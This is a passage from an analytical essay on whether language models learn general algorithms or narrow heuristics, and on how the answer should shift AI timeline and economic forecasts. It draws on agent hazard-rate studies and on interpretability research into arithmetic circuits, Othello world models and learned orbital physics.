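In February 2026, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted a curve with an extra parameter, k, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if it falls as the task goes on. The fitted value was around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. This makes a large difference to forecasts of which tasks agents can complete dependably. If an agent completes ten-hour tasks half the time, a constant rate implies that it completes nine-minute tasks 99 percent of the time. With k at 0.6, it reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about 30 seconds. A third curve fits slightly better still and gives a task length about twenty times longer than that, so Ord concluded that nobody really knows how long a task agents can complete with 99 percent reliability.

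The average failure rate across a set of tasks can fall over time even if the rate doesn't fall within any of them. Suppose an agent fails at 1 percent per minute on half of its tasks and 10 percent per minute on the rest. The average starts at 5.5 percent. After half an hour, nearly all the attempts that haven't failed are on the easier tasks, so the average has fallen to about 1.5 percent, although neither rate has changed. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves Ord used are compatible even with a failure rate that rises within every task.

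Zhao then checked whether a step is equally hard wherever it occurs. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, carried out a chain of simple calculations, each using the previous result. One version had 24 steps, and the other had the same 24 followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version but 573 of 800 at the long one. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on a longer chain.

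So the table above is a useful illustration but a poor model of real agents. Zhao's experiment still supports the basic claim about slips, since the model could usually do the steps it was failing. But someone who holds the heuristics view could reply that a true procedure shouldn't work less well because of numbers it doesn't need yet. The pattern of errors can help settle such cases. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the ordinary network scored 99.6 percent on problems in the upper half of its training range. If its only problem had been independent slips, it should have scored about 99 percent on problems twice as long. It scored far below that, so independent slips over more steps can't explain those failures.

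### Predictions of what models would never do

In June 2024 eggsyntax noted that critics had repeatedly said a task was beyond language models, only for the next version to do it. As recently as 2020, some had argued that a pure language model would never correctly complete "Three plus five equals".

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic, admits to having made the same mistake. Until about 2021 he thought language models were toys, and he expected training on the next token to produce text that lost coherence after a few paragraphs. By 2025 he could no longer find a clear line that models wouldn't cross. One proposed limit was that a model can't surpass its training data, but models trained on chess games by weak players had played better than anyone in those games. Another was that models can't produce new knowledge,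 which Carlini thought might hold. Research in 2026 has since tested that limit.

Carlini contrasted these claims with the claim that a hot-air balloon can't reach the moon, which follows from known physics. No comparable law limits language models. He still suspected that something would stop their exponential improvement, but had "no earthly idea" what.

The record of failed predictions is good evidence against confident claims about particular limits. It is weaker evidence that models have become general, because a developer who hears that models can't do something can train them to do it. The DeepLearning.AI letter *large language models are general but not that general* describes improving a model's knowledge as a more piecemeal process than most people realise. Patel's complaint about training models one skill at a time makes much the same point. Even when models learn a task that a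 critic said they never would, the critic may be right that they learned it as a special case.

Carlini's remedy is for sceptics to specify a level of performance in advance and agree to change their minds if models reach it. This would work best if testers measured performance across a whole family of tasks and kept the questions secret. A developer could then train for the family but not for the particular questions, so success would be harder to dismiss.

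### eggsyntax's estimates

By November 2024, eggsyntax had raised the June estimate for original AI research from 65 to 80 percent, mainly because o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had solved about half of a set of disguised block-stacking puzzles. Earlier models had failed almost all of them.

Later, in *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax was 85 percent confident that language models would contribute meaningfully to AI research and 80 percent confident that they would reach AGI, which eggsyntax defined as a system that could match most people at most kinds of mental work. This confidence came partly from an experiment in which models did some scientific research in simple, invented domains, though unreliably.

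Of the figures 65, 80 and 85, only the first two are estimates of the same thing, so the three can't be read as a steady rise. Contributing meaningfully to research may be easier than doing original research. The later figures also assume that progress continues as expected, without a shortage of data or computing power, while the earlier ones have no such condition. If eggsyntax had given that assumption a 90 percent chance, and no chance of success without it, the 85 percent would have come to about 77 percent overall. The series has no earlier estimate for AGI. Eggsyntax's opinion of the architecture clearly changed, and the later essay finds "no fundamental architectural limitation" on the way to AGI.

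### What to expect if the view is right

A model that has learned general procedures should handle unfamiliar tasks about as well as familiar ones of similar length and difficulty. Its score should fall as the number of steps increases, but changing the names, the setting or a single rule should matter much less. Time horizons should also keep growing as long as developers can reduce errors. On the simple model, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a system can complete, so cutting the error rate by the same percentage at regular intervals makes time horizons grow exponentially. Ord used this to explain the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in early 2025.

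Models should also become able to do original research, though unreliably at first. Eggsyntax expects that if models can do something unreliably now, they will probably do it reliably later. That would support the short timelines that rely on AI speeding up AI research. The forecast is better supported for carrying out a line of research than for choosing one, because the evidence on slips comes largely from tasks where the model already has a plan or a clear goal.

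Abrupt gains are also likely when a model first acquires a procedure. A model that already has one can seem to improve suddenly too, because small gains in accuracy on each step compound over a long task. If its accuracy per step rises from 95 to 99 and then 99.9 percent, its success rate on hundred-step tasks rises from less than 1 percent to 37 and then 90 percent. Forecasters who record only whether the whole task succeeded would miss the earlier progress, so they should also measure accuracy on each step.

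## The case that the distinction should move forecasts little

Forecasters can take the dispute over heuristics and algorithms seriously and still think settling it would barely change their forecasts. A large enough set of heuristics might solve the same problems as a general algorithm, and a trend in capabilities might continue whatever its cause. Even very general models might change the economy slowly, because companies and laws change slowly. Each argument is stronger for some forecasts than for others.

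### Narrow rules that build on one another

In 2024, people interested in the internals of neural networks debated online the hypothesis that a bag of heuristics is all a network contains and all it needs. On this account, each layer applies many simple functions, such as looking up a fact or checking that two conditions both hold, and later layers work on the results. The network as a whole can have broad abilities even though each function is narrow.

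A shift cipher shows how this could happen. It replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Suppose a system has 26 rules for undoing it, each of which moves one letter back one place, so that C becomes B, B becomes A, and A goes round to Z. Applying the rules once decodes a shift of one, and applying them thirteen times decodes a shift of thirteen. The same 26 rules handle all 25 shifts and messages of any length, if the system can keep applying them to their own results. Together with the instruction to repeat them, the rules make up an algorithm.

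Experiments on GPT-4, a 2023 model, found signs of both kinds of competence. It was unusually good at shifting letters by thirteen places, by far the most common shift in its training data, which suggests that it had learned something specific to that shift. But it was also better at small shifts than at large ones, and it did better than expected on a shift of one, which is simple but less common. One commenter concluded that the model was working through the shift step by step and sometimes slipping. The hypothesis's author replied that rules for moving a letter one place, if the model could combine them to a limited extent, would produce the same pattern, and granted that such a set of rules might count as an algorithm by the commenter's definition. The two were describing nearly the same thing on this task, so they would have had little reason to make different forecasts.

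Another commenter objected that the hypothesis doesn't predict anything. Any computation can be broken down into simple functions if you use enough of them, so the hypothesis is compatible with every forecast of what future systems will do. Its author agreed that this was its greatest weakness. The commenter compared the functions to logic gates, which are easy to understand one at a time but not when they form a whole computer. The comparison also applies to forecasting, since you can't tell which program a computer runs just from knowing that it consists of logic gates. A third participant suggested limits that would make the hypothesis testable, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others in the layers below. The author preferred to wait for more experiments.

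Another worry was that chained heuristics might only look like reasoning. A commenter cited a proof that even linear predictors, which are little more than linear regression, can in principle carry out any algorithm if they write out the steps. If something so simple can do this, following an algorithm step by step in writing may be weak evidence of intelligence. The reply was that many simple systems can carry out computation. Folded paper can also, in principle, compute anything a computer can, and a vast origami machine that played excellent Go would still be reasoning about Go.

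The argument shows that narrow parts can make a general whole, so a forecaster shouldn't conclude that a model is narrow just because it contains heuristics. But it doesn't show that training will combine the parts in the right way. Yang and colleagues' ordinary network, for example, failed on expressions well beyond its training range. A forecaster therefore still needs to know whether a model's rules combine correctly on unfamiliar problems, which is most of what the original question was about. The hypothesis also led its author to much the same forecasts as others who hold the heuristics view: uneven abilities and fewer sudden jumps.

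### Extending a trend without knowing its cause

You can predict a child's height next year without knowing anything about hormones. A ten-year-old who is 140 centimetres tall and has been growing 6 centimetres a year will probably be about 146 centimetres at eleven. Extending the same trend to age thirty gives 260 centimetres, which is wrong because bones stop growing, and the earlier measurements don't show that they will.

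Forecasters extrapolate trends in prediction error, benchmark scores and METR's time horizons in a similar way. The argument for doing so is that a trend already reflects whatever models have been learning. If that was mostly heuristics, heuristics were good enough to produce the trend, and a forecaster who had dismissed them would have been wrong. This argument is strongest when the forecast period is short compared with the past record, and when inputs such as computing power and training data keep growing as before.

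The forecast also needs to be about the same thing as the record. A line fitted to programming tasks with automatic tests may continue for years and still be little help in predicting how well AI will manage a company. The heuristics view is strongest here, because it implies that the two kinds of task could have very different trends. On that view, Aschenbrenner's trend line could continue without ever leading to AI that does a researcher's job.

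In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year "if trends continue and we don't slow down", and then added, "We also might not." The forecast depends largely on that condition. You can extrapolate a trend to see what happens if it continues, but to judge whether it will, you need some idea of what has been driving it.

Progress can also exceed the trend. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would previously have done in two. Anyone who had extended the old trend would have predicted only half of that year's gain. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, which implies that without this help the pace would have been only about 1.2 times the old one. METR said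 that the estimate was very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. If the estimate is roughly right, the important change was in how Anthropic developed its models, and a forecaster could have anticipated it without knowing whether the models used heuristics or algorithms to write the code.

The distinction matters again if forecasters expect AI to change the trend by finding new methods. One commenter on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* expected language models to automate the search for better algorithms and find something dramatically better than the transformer. A model built on the new design would then repeat the search more competently. In that case, what transformers can't learn matters little, because their successors might learn it. Another commenter replied that language models are inherently bad at searching unfamiliar domains, and in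 practice were great at retrieving ideas but terrible at suggesting them. eggsyntax answered with a paper on a chess-playing network that seemed to look ahead, but later withdrew it as evidence after a third commenter showed that it didn't establish this.

### Why capable models might change the economy slowly

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean that it will affect society as other powerful technologies have, through products that people and organisations must learn to use. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan divides this process into stages, each with its own speed limits.

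| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | Making a capability reliable enough to use |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Economic indicators | Changing organisations, laws and norms |

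The dispute over heuristics and algorithms is mostly about the first row, although unreliable or narrow models would also slow down the second.

An example with invented numbers shows why the later rows could matter more. Suppose a new drug takes three years to discover and nine years to test and approve. A fairly narrow AI system that makes discovery three times as fast reduces the total from 12 years to 10. A much more general system that makes discovery ten times as fast reduces it to 9.3 years, so the extra generality saves about eight months. If regulators found a safe way to cut testing and approval to two years, the totals with the two systems would be 3 and 2.3 years, and the more general system would shorten the wait by almost a quarter. The importance of generality therefore depends partly on whether institutions change.

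Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect these limits to hold and effects to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they therefore told readers that disappointment with GPT-5 shouldn't make them more sympathetic to their position, and that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make them more sceptical of it.

Their evidence is that people often leave available capabilities unused. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, less than 1 percent of its users were using them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. The first figure is less persuasive because the use of reasoning models rose sharply after GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically. Having to choose a model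 from a menu was an obstacle OpenAI could remove with one product update, whereas hospital procedures and malpractice law should take longer to change.

Another part of the argument depends more on what models learn. Narayanan states in his slides that learning from the internet is over and that AI must now learn by doing. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the original essay, explains this with self-driving cars, which needed years of road trials to gather data for the next version of their software. Trials also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Waymo's cars, for example, once crowded into a parking lot at night and kept honking at one another. If every industry needs its own long series of trials, progress will be slow. But a system with general procedures should need fewer trials, because more of what it learned in one industry would carry over to the next. This speed limit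 therefore depends partly on the heuristics view, and a forecaster who rejects that view should expect the limit to be weaker.

Critics have questioned whether the framework can avoid the issue. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* responds to an interview in which Narayanan described AI systems that chief executives could rely on for most of their big decisions. It objects that such systems would seem to generalise as well as people do, which makes "normal" an odd description. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will come to do everything people can do, and do it better. theahura suggests that AI could get there if developers paid people to record themselves doing a task and then trained on the recordings. This wouldn't require general procedures, since developers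 could cover one job after another. A forecaster could therefore expect rapid automation even from models that accumulate heuristics, if the recordings were cheap enough and the jobs didn't keep changing.

Narayanan and Kapoor's recent statements keep their main claim but limit it more clearly. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Four months later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected human and organisational change to limit the pace more than capabilities do. But they also announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards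 recursive self-improvement, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The heuristics view predicts something close to that chasm, so even people who think adoption matters most now have a reason to study how far abilities carry over from one kind of task to another.

The argument about slow adoption doesn't cover misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything, as Kapoor and Narayanan explain in a May 2026 post in their newsletter, which has the same title as the essay. For misuse they rely on a separate argument about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and about how well society can prepare. Somebody forecasting employment in 2030 might reasonably ignore most of the debate about heuristics, but somebody forecasting whether AI will find a new kind of security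 flaw can't, because the harm could follow soon after the capability.

### How much the answer would change a forecast

A short calculation can show whether the distinction matters for a particular forecast. Let q be the probability that models learn general procedures. If the event has probability a when they do and probability b when they don't, then

probability of the event = q × a + (1 − q) × b

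Changing q changes the forecast by the change in q times the difference between a and b. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, not estimates.

| Event by a given date | a | b | Forecast if q = 0.4 | Forecast if q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system completes a research project unaided | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Most large companies reorganise their work around AI | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

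The same change of opinion about models moves the first forecast by 15 percentage points and the second by only 3. Even going from certainty that models learn only heuristics to certainty that they learn general procedures would move the second forecast by just 10 points. It therefore makes sense for forecasters to write down a and b for the event they care about before arguing about q. If composed heuristics work as well as general procedures, b should be close to a. If adoption is the bottleneck, a and b should be close for economic events but may still be far apart for research or misuse.

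It can also take strong evidence to move q from 0.4 to 0.7. Evidence favors one view over the other only if its probability beforehand was different under each. Suppose a new model passes a test, and the probability of this was 0.9 under the general-procedures view and 0.8 under the heuristics view. The result is only 1.125 times as likely under the first view, so q should rise from 0.4 to about 0.43. If the probability under the heuristics view had been 0.3 instead, the result would be three times as likely under the first view, and q should rise to about 0.67. Reaching 0.7 would take evidence 3.5 times as likely under the first view. A dramatic result may therefore barely change q if both sides expected it, even if it is important for other reasons. Nobody can do this calculation if one side decides what its view implied only after seeing the result.

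### A missing ingredient and the range of dates

Forecasters often add years to their timelines if they think models learn heuristics. But if models lack some ingredient, the range of possible dates also widens, because somebody might find it soon. One commenter on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* accepted that doubts about generality lengthen expected timelines, but not by enough, or with enough certainty, to rule out very short ones.

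Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster who trusts the trend lines thinks there is an 80 percent chance that powerful AI will arrive between 3 and 9 years from now, with the rest split equally between earlier and later dates. A second forecaster thinks it requires a breakthrough that has a 5 percent chance of happening each year and would lead to powerful AI almost immediately. The second forecaster's median is about 14 years, and their 80 percent range runs from about 2 years to 45. That range is much wider than the first forecaster's and starts slightly earlier.

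In this example, how much the dispute matters depends on the forecast's time horizon. The first forecaster gives powerful AI a less than 10 percent chance of arriving within two years and the second gives it about 10 percent, so changing q would hardly affect a two-year forecast. Within ten years, the first gives it more than 90 percent and the second about 40, so raising q from 0.4 to 0.7 would add at least 15 percentage points.

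## What studies of model internals have found

Test scores often can't show whether a model used heuristics or an algorithm, so some researchers look inside the network. They mostly study arithmetic, board games and other small tasks, because they know what a correct procedure must do.

### How researchers find a circuit

The two main kinds of component in a transformer are attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each position. A neuron's activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds to the input. Even a model with a few billion parameters has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers start by finding the ones that matter for a task.

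The main technique in these studies is activation patching. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, gave a model the prompt "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's output with the output it had produced for another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the model became less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, the component mattered for the calculation. The components with the largest effects make up the circuit. To check the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of each component outside it with that component's average output over many arithmetic problems. This removes information about the particular problem, so the model can answer correctly only if the circuit is enough by itself.

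In probing, a simpler technique, researchers train a small classifier to read a quantity, such as one digit of the answer, from the activations. As Li, Guo and Andreas explain in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), a successful probe shows only that the information is present. To learn whether the network uses it, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answer changes.

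### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied four open models: the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The models had to add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers and give the answer as a single token, which for the smaller Llama model meant numbers up to 1,000. The researchers looked for the circuit using only problems the model got right.

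In that model, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where the middle and late layers of neurons produced the answer. This circuit accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer. Identifying the circuit located the calculation but didn't explain how it works, so the researchers then examined single neurons. They found that about 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 percent, were enough to get most answers right.

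Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when one of the numbers in the problem was even or fell within a certain range. The researchers sorted 91 percent of the most important neurons into types like these, counting a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped enough with the pattern. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The model could still solve many of the affected problems because each answer drew on several types of heuristic.

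Problems that the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less total support. The mistakes therefore didn't come from a shortage of rules, and fixing them would mean strengthening the existing rules rather than adding more.

The researchers also examined Pythia at intervals during training, from step 23,000, when it first became good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At every stage, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced some earlier method.

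This is strong evidence that these neurons matter and respond to narrow patterns, but weaker evidence that the network has no broader procedure. The researchers chose the pattern types by looking at the neurons, and part of an algorithm can also respond to a narrow pattern. For example, the part of a column-addition machine that writes the last digit would look like a last-digit rule.

### Circles and rotations

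Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that models represent each digit of a number separately, as a position on a circle, like the hour on a ten-hour clock. In the best layer of Mistral 7B, probes that read these positions recovered every number in the validation set. The representation partly carries over to number words, since probes of the same kind, with no training on such words, identified up to 69 percent of the numbers from "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B.

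Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models add by rotating such circles. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activations for a number a fit a combination of a itself and four pairs of values,

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair gives the position of a hand on a dial with T marks. To add two numbers, the network turns each dial by both amounts. For 27 + 68, the dials would work like this:

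| Marks on the dial | Position for 27 | Position for 68 | Position after adding | What it implies about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | It is odd |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 27 | 68 | 95 | It is 95 or 195 |

The part of the code that grows with the number then rules out 195. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that networks use dials because this part alone is too noisy to give exact answers. Earlier researchers had found the same method in tiny networks trained only on clock-style addition.

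The two researchers tested the idea by replacing GPT-J's real activations for a number with their nine-value approximation. At the best layer, the approximation had about 86 percent of the effect of the real activations. They also identified the layers that build the code for the answer and the later layers that turn it into a token. But they couldn't isolate the step in between, where the network would have to combine the codes for the two numbers, perhaps through the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. GPT-J also represents numbers from 100 upwards differently, so they have described an orderly method for small numbers but haven't shown that it works for numbers of any length.

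### One mechanism or several?

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they were largely describing the same networks. A neuron that responds to even answers could be using the two-mark dial, and one that responds to answers between 150 and 180 could be using the number's rough size. The circles describe how the network stores numbers, the rotation describes how it combines them, and the heuristics describe what single neurons respond to.

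Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, connect the levels more directly. They found separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits. While Llama 3 8B was working on 347 + 231 (578), they inserted the ones group's activity from 261 + 512 (773). The model tended to answer 573, with only the last digit changed. One neuron in the ones group responded to even answers, and one in the hundreds group responded to answers from 900 to 999. They suggest that the heuristics may be pieces of these digit circuits, although they checked this only by inspecting a small set of neurons.

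However, the digit circuits divide the network only roughly. Together they include about 60 percent of the neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B, far more than the 1.5 percent that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The swaps also often failed. Inserting another sum's hundreds digit produced the predicted answer 68.5 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 33.5 percent in the 70-billion-parameter version.

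Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds along parallel pathways. As Baeumel and colleagues summarise it, one pathway estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit. These pathways closely resemble the two heuristics that solved 226 + 68 in the earlier example, and they would also fit a network that stores numbers on dials.

Researchers still dispute how the parts handle carrying. On a hundred-mark dial, turning from 27 to 95 includes the carry automatically. With separate digit circuits, the carry has to come from somewhere else. Baeumel and colleagues left sums with carries out of their main experiments. In a follow-up, they inserted the ones digit from a sum in which 7 + 5 produces a carry. The last digit of the model's answer usually changed, but the tens digit usually didn't go up by one, so the network seems to handle carries outside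 the ones circuit.

### Looking one digit ahead

Models also make predictable errors when carrying. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to produce the first digit before the others, but a carry that starts in the last column can change the first digit. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models deal with this by checking only the next column.

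In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so 1 carries into the hundreds and the answer must start with 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9. Whether they produce a carry depends on the ones column, so a model that looks only one digit ahead has to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

The researchers predicted that such a model would get the first digit right 97.4 percent of the time, because only one of the 19 possible tens sums requires the model to guess. Gemma-7B got 97 to 98 percent and Mistral-7B got 95 to 97 percent. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the prediction treats all 19 sums as equally likely. If every digit is equally common, one pair in ten adds up to 9, and a model that guessed in those cases would be right 95 percent of the time overall. Gemma beat 95 percent, so it probably picks up some information about the ones column.

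A more direct test gives better support for the idea. The researchers wrote separate sets of sums for each kind of carry and found that both models made most of their first-digit errors when the tens digits added up to 9. Llama 3 8B, which writes three digits per token, had the same weakness at the boundary between tokens. The limit matters more when a model adds more numbers. With four numbers, a column can carry as much as 3, so 9 of the 37 possible sums of the tens digits leave the first digit uncertain. Accuracy fell as the sums included more numbers, roughly as the researchers had predicted.

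Forecasters can use results like this one, because a description of how models add led to correct predictions about which sums they would get wrong. But the limit applies only to models that have to write the answer straight away. A model that first works through the columns from right to left in a chain of thought doesn't need to look ahead. The study also left open whether larger models look further ahead.

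### Keeping track of a shuffle

Li and colleagues at MIT trained small language models to keep track of a changing situation. The models received a series of instructions for rearranging three or five objects and had to predict the order after every step. Computer scientists can translate many other tracking problems, including evaluating logical expressions, into the five-object version.

Some of the networks combined neighbouring instructions. One layer worked out the joint effect of each pair, the next combined the pairs into fours, and so on. Because the groups double in length with each layer, seven layers can cover 100 instructions. The researchers found no evidence that the networks used the more obvious method of following the instructions one at a time.

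Other networks started with a shortcut based on parity. Every rearrangement is equivalent to either an odd or an even number of swaps, and counting the odd rearrangements shows whether their combined result is odd or even. With five objects, this cuts the possible final orders from 120 to 60. These networks then narrowed down the remaining orders by combining instructions in groups.

Networks that used parity as a shortcut generally did worse on long sequences than networks that only combined instructions, which usually stayed accurate for longer. The networks that used parity still predicted it correctly at lengths where they no longer got the order right. Both kinds were nearly perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and then got worse quickly. Finding something that resembles an algorithm inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network can handle problems of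 any length.

Which method a network learned depended on its design and earlier training, and hardly at all on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models usually combined instructions if they had already trained on ordinary text and used parity if they hadn't. Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined the method. Training a model on parity first could also make it more likely to learn the parity shortcut. A circuit found in one model may therefore not exist in another, even one with the same design and training data.

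### Boards inside game-playing networks

In this research, a world model is an internal representation of the situation behind the data. The standard test case is Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip their opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without showing it a board. The paper reports that probes could read the disc positions from the network's activations, and that altering this internal representation of the board changed the moves the network predicted.

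*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a probe can easily read the Othello board from a model's internals if it classifies each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found representations of the board in seven language models.

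Othello-GPT also contains many heuristics. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that updates the ownership of three squares when a player has just moved to A4 and the next two squares in the line are occupied. The researchers fitted short sets of if-then rules to the 2,048 neurons in one layer, and the rules described 913 of them well.

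The researchers next switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal in Othello. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.8 percent when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons do what the rules describe, but in most cases the network still gave the move some probability, so it must have other ways of recognising legal moves. A world model and a large collection of heuristics can exist in the same network. Othello also suits heuristics because its board has a fixed size, so a finite set of rules can cover every position.

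In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained networks use the board to learn new tasks, by giving them small sets of examples from tasks that depended only on the position of the discs. A network that relied on the board should treat two games alike if they reach the same position, but a trained transformer did this no more consistently than an untrained one. When networks were trained to reconstruct the board, they often made errors but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had mostly learned only as much about the board as their original task required.

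### From orbits to gravity

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the rest. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The transformer's predictions implied a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses.

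Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaves as if it has learned separate heuristics for different tasks. An alternative explanation is that the way they presented the data made Newton's law unusually hard to learn. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that they divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens. At the start of training, the network had no information about which tokens were close together, and it never learned this accurately, so it couldn't reliably calculate distances, let alone forces.

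Liu and colleagues gave a transformer ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training to make it more stable. When it could see the previous 100 positions, its activations closely matched the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit, which is how Johannes Kepler described planetary motion before Newton. When it could see only two positions, they closely matched the gravitational force. A simple approximation shows why:

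next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

To predict accurately from only two positions, a network almost has to work out the acceleration, which equals the force in this simulation. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Doing this also gave more accurate predictions, so nothing in training favoured Newton's method.

The reply shows that a transformer can represent the force under the right conditions, but not that the network could use the force on a new problem, since Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't repeat the test of learning from new examples. For forecasters, the important point is that predictive accuracy was a poor guide to which law the network had learned. An ellipse is enough to predict a single planet's path around its sun, but would fail if a second star passed through the system.

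### What circuits can tell forecasters

Most of these studies concern models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and the largest open model among them has 70 billion. Many of the tasks can be done in a single forward pass and involve numbers below 1,000. But the models that matter for forecasts in late 2026 write out long chains of thought and use tools. Finding that a model uses a heuristic to add 226 and 68 in one pass is weak evidence about whether such a system could plan an experiment.

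The evidence should therefore change most forecasts only a little. People who think models learn general procedures mainly expect to find them in larger models and in written reasoning, so heuristics in a small model's arithmetic would hardly surprise them. To use invented numbers, if the chance of finding these heuristics was 80 percent on their view and 95 percent on the heuristics view, the discovery would lower the probability of general procedures from 50 to about 46 percent.

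A circuit would be more informative if researchers used it to predict performance on untested inputs, as in the work on carrying. Knowing when training produces general methods would also help. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared a model trained on nine-digit addition with one trained on three-digit addition. A probe could read a number's last digit from a clock-like code in the nine-digit model's first layer with 84 percent accuracy, but it scored only 11 percent on the three-digit model, about the same as guessing. This fits the argument that harder and more varied problems make separate rules impractical, although the three-digit model might store the same information in a later layer.

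*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests whether the same neurons handle a calculation when it appears as symbols, as a word problem or as code. It cites Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that models solve word problems by first forming an abstract representation of the operation and then calculating. This is slight evidence for generality, because one representation can serve many word problems. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) supports the heuristics view on another simple task, but notes that a model could contain both heuristics and an exact method.

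Reasoning models may carry out a general procedure through their written steps, so researchers also need to explain how those steps work together. An early sentence can affect all the later ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) extends activation patching to written reasoning.

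## How models do when a familiar task is altered

Researchers can look for general procedures in a model by taking a task it does well, changing one of the task's assumptions and measuring how far the score falls. This requires only the model's answers, so it works even on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

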